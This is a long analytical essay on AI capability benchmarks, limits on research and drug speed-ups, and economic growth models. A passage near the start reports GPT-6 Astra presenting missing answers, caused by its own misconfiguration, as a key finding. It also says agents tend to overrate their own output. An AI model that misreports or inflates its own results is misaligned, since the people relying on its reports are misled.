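Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can complete. A user would hardly notice an improvement from 95% to 97.5% on a single step, yet it doubles the horizon. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially while each new model seems only slightly more careful than the last. In the table, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so the same arithmetic can account for much of the gap between METR's two figures. The gap for Mythos Preview is somewhat larger, presumably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

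The assumption of independence fails when an agent checks and repairs its work. If the agent fixes four mistakes out of five, the effective error rate drops from 5% to 1% per step, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. To do this, the agent has to notice a mistake in time to undo it. This is easier for coding agents, because a program that doesn't run produces an error message.

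Elsewhere, agents often need an outside check on their work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents that do freelance projects and tend to overrate their own output. The Center therefore added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief. The first agent revises until the critic approves or the budget runs out. This improved the results, but a critic may have the same weaknesses as the worker. An automated judge that the Center built and tuned on older models accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human judges accepted 6.25%.

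An agent can also see the evidence of a mistake and misread it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

Mistakes may also cluster. A model might understand 95% of its assignments perfectly and misread the other 5% from the first step. Its average success per step would still be 95%, but it would complete 95% of its jobs instead of 36%. Real systems fall in between. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and every attempt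 independent, this would imply 91% accuracy on a single attempt. If the model always failed on the same questions, its single-attempt accuracy would be 62.5%, and retrying would not help.

### Games without instructions

The best evidence that AI has become more general comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that makes practice as useless as possible. François Chollet, whose objections to the intelligence explosion appear above, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions. An AI system has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by trying things, and then reach the goal. A perfect score requires doing this as efficiently as people in every game. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

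In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, passes its moves back and manages what it remembers. The Foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure and calls the test saturated. The Foundation regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition.

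The Foundation is right if the purpose is to compare models. But the 99.9% score also matters for judging what AI can do, because people use a model together with the software around it, including its memory features. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat patterns from their training data. However, the games have fixed rules and a goal that a computer can recognise, so they test adaptation to unfamiliar situations but not judgment about what is worth doing.

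Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, tried to test breadth more informally in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 assignments in unrelated fields. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Claude turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, apparently without any public instructions, and wrote six games for it that worked on the first try. Told to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects are coming up. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments.

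Mollick concludes that the model is "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", and says the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors. He bases this on his own trials, using assignments he chose and judged himself, and only a year of trading could show whether the business earns $20,000. He also notes that his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

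### Work that a client would accept

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects that someone has already paid a person to do. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and about $630. An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

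When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The highest score since then is 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The first figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. The Chinese outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the others. Scale Labs' table doesn't include Astra or Fable 5.2, so the index is several months behind the best models.

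Some of the improvement came from a more generous set-up. The original agents had $30 to spend on each project, while most of the new ones had $50, and Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. The new agents also had up to 24 hours, professional software and the critic. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had much the same help and scored at most about half as high as Fable 5, so a good part of the gain probably comes from the model. The median human price was $200, so if Fable 5 used its full $150, the saving on a typical project could be small even where the work passes.

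The projects also show that time horizons are limited as a general measure of ability. In the index, a model's success rate doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A claim that AI can do "week-long tasks" therefore applies to software and similar work, and doesn't mean that an AI with a one-week horizon could do any job that takes a person a week or less.

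The failures have also changed. Among the early agents' failed projects, 46% were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. The newer work is closer to professional standard and harder to reject at a glance. Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked good until someone examined the prongs that hold the stone. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

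Scores are higher on a test that a program can mark. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* sets 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry, such as laying out a circuit board or analysing cancer survival data, and compares each result with a hidden reference. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads, fully completing 45.9% of the tasks and averaging 77.4% when partly correct work earns credit. Buyers need to know which of these two numbers a company is advertising, because a nearly correct circuit board doesn't work.

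Epoch AI found a similar gap when Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on learning a house style from examples, where Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart.

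A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newest models, and none met the standard. We can learn little from Epoch's tasks about how well AI would handle insurance claims, for example. Epoch had also removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered is sensible, but it means the average score can stay low while AI takes over more and more of the job.

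The chart example also shows why AI can become useful more suddenly than it becomes capable. When work meets only 65% of the requirements, a person has to find and fix the rest, which sometimes takes as long as starting from scratch. Once the work is reliably acceptable, the person can stop checking. I. J. Good suggested that a mechanical brain might be of little use until it neared a critical size. That seems to apply here, except that each task has its own critical size and AI passes them one at a time.

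In all of these tests, the AI still receives an assignment that someone else has defined. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but warn that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, so someone else has already found out what the client wants.

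### Research and software inside companies

Research is a hard test of generality because much of it is choosing what to do, and it is an important test for recursive self-improvement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. These are only two cases, and the authors weren't neutral judges, since they had already answered the same questions in their own way. NeurIPS also rejects most of what people submit.

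METR's November tests point in the same direction, though. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America attributes the gap to this method, because it works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once, but is harder to apply to choices such as a research direction, where success may take months to show. If that explanation is correct, judgment should improve more slowly than coding, but that doesn't imply that judgment will stop improving.

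Software offers the clearest comparison between how much AI produces and how much of it people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with everything else, and AI had apparently not sped up those steps nearly as much. For the same reason, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that the company released eight times as much software.

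Naam compares the benchmark curves with AI's performance on internal tasks at AI companies. OpenAI published figures in September and November on how often its AI succeeds at internal tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart for one period. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's horizons from general capability scores gives figures 41 and 33 times as long, or almost nine hours for OpenAI. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

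The two scales measure human time differently. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code may need only a tenth as long. Naam acknowledges this. Without a correction for this difference, the gap is 33-fold, which is five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to about three- or fourfold, or roughly two doublings.

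The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. Suppose 15% of the requests at a company are impossible because they are ambiguous or a tool is broken. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed at 94% of the feasible ones. On the curve for Mythos Preview above, this would cut the 80% horizon from four hours to one. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and says the uncertainty in this correction doesn't change his conclusions much.

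Naam's more important claim is that the gap between the benchmark and real work is growing. A fixed lag would only delay the forecasters' predictions, but a widening gap would mean their growth rate is wrong. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. This is good evidence against reading the date of automation off the chart. However, it covers only four months at one company, and researchers probably gave their agents vaguer and more ambitious requests as the models improved, which would lower the measured success rate.

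METR and the forecasters had already conceded part of the point. *AI 2027* warned that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly, and METR itself had estimated the tenfold difference between programmers and experts. METR released its new, more open-ended tasks on the day Naam's article appeared. How much the benchmark trend reveals about the future is still disputed. Within weeks of each other, Thezvi judged that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027* and Naam judged that it was far behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice between company-wide measures and individual tasks.

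### Robots outside the laboratory

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which make up 34% of working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, but nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled environments. The estimate combines the abilities of many kinds of machine, so it doesn't mean that any one robot can do three-quarters of the physical tasks.

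Robots are also expensive. They can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Each year, robots have become able to do only about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, half of the quarter they still can't do would remain out of reach after 34 years.

General AI models could break this trend. Companies usually train a special model for each kind of robot, but Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. RoboDojo is a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically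 for robots. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi describes a video Anthropic released of physical robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under the model's control.

Brooks doubts that such progress will produce skilful hands. In a September 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he argued that companies were trying to teach dexterity from videos of people at work, although people rely heavily on touch. A video of someone turning a key shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press or what the person feels when the key sticks. Nobody has a store of touch data comparable to the text and images that made language and vision models possible.

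The usual reply is that people have said similar things about other fields of AI and been wrong. "Robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too," wrote Alex Albert of Anthropic, whom thezvi quotes. The bitter lesson, a phrase coined by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human insight into a problem. Fable 5.2's score supports Albert to some extent, because the model had only camera images. But a simulation reproduces friction and contact only roughly, and a video of a robot opening a bottle doesn't show how often it drops one. The bitter lesson also depends on having plenty of data, and Brooks's complaint is that there isn't enough.

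Better software would do less to lower the cost. It could let a cheap robot arm do the work of an expensive one, but someone would still have to build and maintain it. For at least the next few years, an AI that is very good at computer work will probably need people to do most of its physical work. That affects both how it could cure a disease and how it could take control.

### Which sceptical claims have failed

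Sceptics have a poor record of naming tests that AI can't pass. When the ARC Prize began in June 2024, its founders declared that progress towards AGI had stalled. Little more than two years later, Astra scored 62.7% on a new and harder version of their test. Scale Labs' description of automation as "near zero" was accurate in October 2025 but out of date by July 2026. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has since coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write an operating system that starts up on a laptop.

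Sceptics have done much better when they argued that passing a test isn't the same as doing the job. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus argued that METR's original chart rested on a flawed premise and that the publicity around it went far beyond what a study of programming problems could support. The trend he distrusted has continued for software. Outside software, the Remote Labor Index supports him, since how long a person takes to do its tasks doesn't predict whether AI will succeed at them. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to remain a normal technology, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

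Brooks was also right about robots and jobs. In the same 2017 essay, he ridiculed a forecast that robots would replace 95% of the million grounds and maintenance workers in the US within 10 to 20 years. No robots did that work then, and nine years later the forecast still looks absurd.

"AI lacks judgment" is a safer claim than "AI can't do this test", partly because it is harder to refute. It would become empty if sceptics withdrew every example of judgment as soon as a model managed it, but for now they can still point to examples that models fail at. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He had thought AI models were past this difficulty, so the newest model seems to have got worse at one kind of judgment while getting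 better at nearly everything OpenAI chose to measure.

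## Why a right answer is not yet a solved problem

An AI with excellent judgment could still need many years to cure a disease, because working out what to try is only part of the job. Someone has to grow the cells, recruit the patients, wait for the treatment to take effect and show a regulator that it is safe. People who imagine a sudden rescue tend to leave these steps out. The editor who annotated Good's 1962 essay worried that some problems might defeat even a very good machine. Many problems would also take a long time to solve even if the thinking were easy for the machine.

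### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any process in which some steps get faster and others don't. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The steps AI can't help with still take 1 − p, and the others now take p/s.

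Suppose a project takes ten years: two for thinking and eight for trials and approvals. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in about a week. The trials and approvals still take eight years, so the project ends just under two years early. An AI that thought a million times faster would save only one more week.

The table shows how long the same ten-year project would take for other values of p and s.

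| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8.02 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 17 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 13 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Going down a column makes a large difference, but going from 10 times to 100 times faster makes little difference except in the bottom rows. For most projects, then, how many of the steps AI can speed up matters more than how clever the AI is.

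The usual reply is that these shares aren't fixed. Suppose the eight years consist of four consecutive two-year trials, and only the fourth succeeds. An AI that chose better candidates might succeed at the second trial, which would save four years without shortening any trial. Or the researchers could run all four trials at once and finish testing in two years. With the thinking down to a week, the ten-year project would then take just over two years.

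Running trials side by side can cost more, since the researchers can't stop at the first success, and it needs four groups of patients at the same time. It also works only if the researchers have all four candidates at the start. If the idea for the fourth comes from what went wrong with the third, they have to wait for the third trial's results.

Amdahl's law is a good guide to how much time AI will save only if people keep doing a job in the same way. Even if AI changes how they do it, better planning cannot make the project shorter than its longest unavoidable step, which here is a single two-year trial.

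### Decades of biology in a few years

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a well-known October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tries to work out how much intelligence would speed up science. He assumes that what he calls powerful AI already exists. It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work on its own for weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

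He rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, and he lists five things that can limit its usefulness:

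- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely buys only ten more days.
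- *People.* Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that work but have had much less impact than they could have had.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Despite all this, he expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold speed-up requires AI to shorten or avoid steps that take up at least 90% of the time biological research now takes.

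Amodei argues that it can. He guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. They are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

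He thinks that 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years might be possible, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would speed up progress at least a hundredfold, but the one-year case is harder because experiments have a minimum length and researchers need several rounds of them. One year may be too short for even two rounds, while five years leaves room for several, and any number of projects can go through them in parallel.

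The argument about CRISPR relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity now because biologists know which odd feature of bacteria turned out to be useful, but a researcher in the 1980s would have had to pick it out from many others. The success of a small group of scientists may also have causes other than skill, since early success brings money, equipment and good students. An AI that had read everything could follow up far more leads than any person, which partly answers the point about hindsight, but following up a lead in biology usually means doing an experiment.

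Amodei's more specific predictions are rougher still, as he says himself. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks cuts of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, a century of progress would cut the death rate by 87%, so a compressed century would fall a little short of 95% unless the pace also improved. An 87% cut would still be extraordinary, and the exact figure matters much less than whether AI can avoid most of the waiting.

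Nobody can test the forecast yet, because the period it covers begins only when powerful AI exists. Current models meet parts of his description, but METR's and Epoch's tests indicate that they don't yet choose research directions or judge their own work as well as a good scientist does.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a more formal version of the same idea. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a long list of tasks that are all essential. If Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the individual tasks, with weights α for their importance, then

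Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1. Tasks are then "weak links", so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

When σ is 1/2, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …). If there are two tasks, and AI raises the output of the task with weight p from 1 to s while the other stays at 1, this is Amdahl's law. An economy has more freedom than a single project, because people whose work the machines take over can move to the tasks that are still slow.

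How far output can rise depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose machines do 80% of the work infinitely well and no workers switch tasks. Output can rise at most fivefold if σ is 0.5, but 625-fold if σ is 0.8. Weak links guarantee a limit, but it may be so high that it hardly matters for decades. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital and labour replace each other across the economy. That isn't quite the same as substitution between tasks, but it suggests a low limit.

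In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The firm gains nothing at first, since the costs are equal. It gains later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries studied. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower, because the weak links would have limited the gains from better machines on tasks already automated.

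They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. As with the self-improvement loop, the assumptions must fail before then. In both futures, automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation, but growth can't explode until machines have taken over the last weak links.

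These numbers are tentative. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its data on which tasks firms had automated in each year came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The paper calls this measurement "heroic", which seems fair. Coey (2026), writing shortly before the latest draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, took the paper to imply that output would be 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. He thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between economists and people who work in AI.

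Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk by Jones. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier. An economy doubles in less than six years at 13%, and in about two and a half at 30%. Both rates are far higher than any the United States has sustained over a long period, so even Jones, the more cautious of the two, allows for enormous change within a working lifetime.

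Jones and Tonetti's model and Amodei's essay are partly compatible. A cure for a common cancer could save millions of lives while adding little to measured economic output, so medicine could advance rapidly while growth stayed modest. The two differ on the last slow steps. Amodei expects AI to find ways around them, for example by developing tests on cells that replace tests on live animals. Jones and Tonetti allow for such new procedures but assume they arrive at a pace based on past automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a reason for caution from his own field: computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If AI learns to make that sort of decision well, past automation will be a poor guide to that pace.

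### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has hardly any slow steps, because a mathematician needs no patients or cell cultures and a computer can check a finished proof. More intelligence should therefore produce results faster in mathematics than in any other science, and it did so in the autumn of 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The manuscripts contained a new result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one class of objects, according to The Next Web's report that month, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

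Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the problem with Claude but didn't expect its methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

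Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and he says a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another isn't circular here. An AI model works statistically and can make plausible mistakes, while Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, applies fixed rules of logic and rejects any step that doesn't follow. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

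The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks.

1. The hypothesis itself has to be correctly stated in code. Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had examined.
2. The whole library has to compile. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
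3. The theorem that the code proves has to be the Riemann Hypothesis and not something that merely looks like it. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Each logical step has to be valid. Several checkers confirmed this, including two that come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false argument. They worked on a passive copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

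The third check is easy to overlook. A computer can confirm a flawless proof of the wrong theorem, and only people can decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Mathematicians had settled this for the Riemann Hypothesis years earlier, but someone has to examine the statement of a new theorem, such as many of those in OpenAI's manuscripts, before the computer's check is worth much.

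Anthropic sold shares to the public in the same week, so its employee had an obvious interest in a spectacular result. That interest doesn't matter here, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check on Alpöge's files. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic, by contrast, had to trust METR's judgment about evidence they couldn't see. The certification covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised version, which many other results in mathematics assume.

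Official recognition is taking much longer than checking the proof did. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. OpenAI's September claim to have solved another of the institute's prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, also has no formal recognition. ETV Bharat reports that many people find the claim credible, but mathematicians are arguing about who deserves the credit.

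According to IBTimes Australia, the Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. This is a loss, because mathematicians usually want a proof to show why something is true and what else follows from it. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof people understood would complete a dictionary between different branches of mathematics. Alpöge hopes to simplify the argument and explain it himself, though he says Claude often outpaced him.

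The proof has immediate consequences within mathematics, since every result that assumed the classical hypothesis is now true without the assumption. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that it has no immediate practical applications outside mathematics. AI answered one of the hardest questions people have ever asked, and a day later there was hardly any doubt that the answer was right, but it has changed little in the lives of anyone except some mathematicians.

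### A drug that AI designed

New medicines would change many lives, but a computer can't check whether a drug works. AI can still help develop one, as it did with rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease gradually scars the lungs, and existing drugs can slow it but not reverse it. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had linked to fibrosis before, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

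The early work took only about 18 months, from the choice of target to a molecule ready for the tests that precede human trials, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). In June 2025, the company reported the results of a 12-week Phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients. The trial successfully tested safety, which was its main purpose. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could also breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after a deep breath than at the start, as Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports.

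That result is encouraging but small, since adults normally breathe out several litres. A 12-week trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts. The drug therefore went into a Phase III trial, the large test on which regulators usually base their decision, and the first patient took it in September 2026. In this trial, 320 patients will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, told Insilico Medicine (2026) that final approval would take three to four years from the start of Phase III, under favourable conditions. If the drug works, patients could then get it in 2029 or 2030.

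If AI had done the 18 months of early work in an afternoon, they would get it a year and a half sooner, but the final stage alone will still take at least three years. Amdahl's law applies here too. These figures overstate the share of the total time that AI would save, because they leave out the animal tests and the earlier human trials.

Amodei would reply that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and small benefits take more patients to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (d/e)² patients in each group, where e is the drug's average benefit and d is the typical variation between patients. If the benefit is a quarter of the variation, each group needs 256 patients. If it is half, each needs 64. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter, so if AI designed much better drugs, researchers could finish recruiting sooner and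 regulators would have easier decisions.

He also points out that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took only nine months to win approval, and thinks two would have been enough. But vaccine trials in a pandemic are a favourable case. Thousands of volunteers were exposed to the virus every week, so the researchers soon had enough infections to compare the groups. With a disease that destroys the lungs over several years, researchers have to wait a year to learn whether patients are better off after a year, however good the drug is.

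The only way around this is to measure something that changes early and reliably predicts the later outcome. Insilico's latest result, published in Nature Biotechnology in 2026, is an attempt to do this for ageing. Researchers applied six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in their blood, to samples from 42 patients in the Phase IIa trial. All six gave a lower age after treatment with rentosertib. If such clocks were reliable, a trial of a drug against ageing could take weeks instead of decades.

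The clocks may not be trustworthy, because a drug could change the proteins that a clock measures without making anyone live longer. The only way to prove that a drug extends life is to wait and see how long people live. Amodei says that probably the most important thing missing is reliable measures of ageing, which a drug can't improve without improving health. Insilico's founder and chief executive is also the study's first author, and the company has a strong incentive to present its drug favourably.

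The reply to Amdahl's law depends mostly on whether AI makes failure less common, and one drug can't show that. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, developers would need half as many candidates for each approved drug, even if every trial took as long as before. Estimating such a change would take results from dozens of drugs. By Insilico's account, rentosertib is the first drug designed with generative AI to reach Phase III, so those results are years away. Even if the trial fails, AI will have helped the company test the drug sooner, which has some value.

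### Solutions that people already have

Doctors have had a vaccine against polio since 1955, but polio still exists. Vaccinating nearly every child in the world requires money, roads, refrigerators, local staff, parents who trust them and, in some places, a ceasefire. None of this calls for a scientific breakthrough. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama bases much of his scepticism about superintelligence on such obstacles.

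Amodei accepts that AI will find such problems harder than biology. He mentions corruption, weak institutions and people's suspicion of treatments that work, and he doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy to an AI. He is still fairly optimistic about health. Campaigns have wiped out smallpox, and he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Technology can sometimes reduce the organisation needed. A health service would find it much easier to give people a one-time malaria vaccine than to treat every new infection.

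His hopes for growth are less secure. He describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000 a year, reaches China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level, and no large region has ever grown at 20% a year for a decade.

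Rich countries are also slow to use what they have. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages between a new method and its effects on society. *Invention* produces a new AI method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into products people can use. In *adoption*, a person or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* comes last and often requires changes to organisations, habits and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. Benchmarks measure progress in invention, and to some extent in innovation, but the economic effects come mostly with diffusion.

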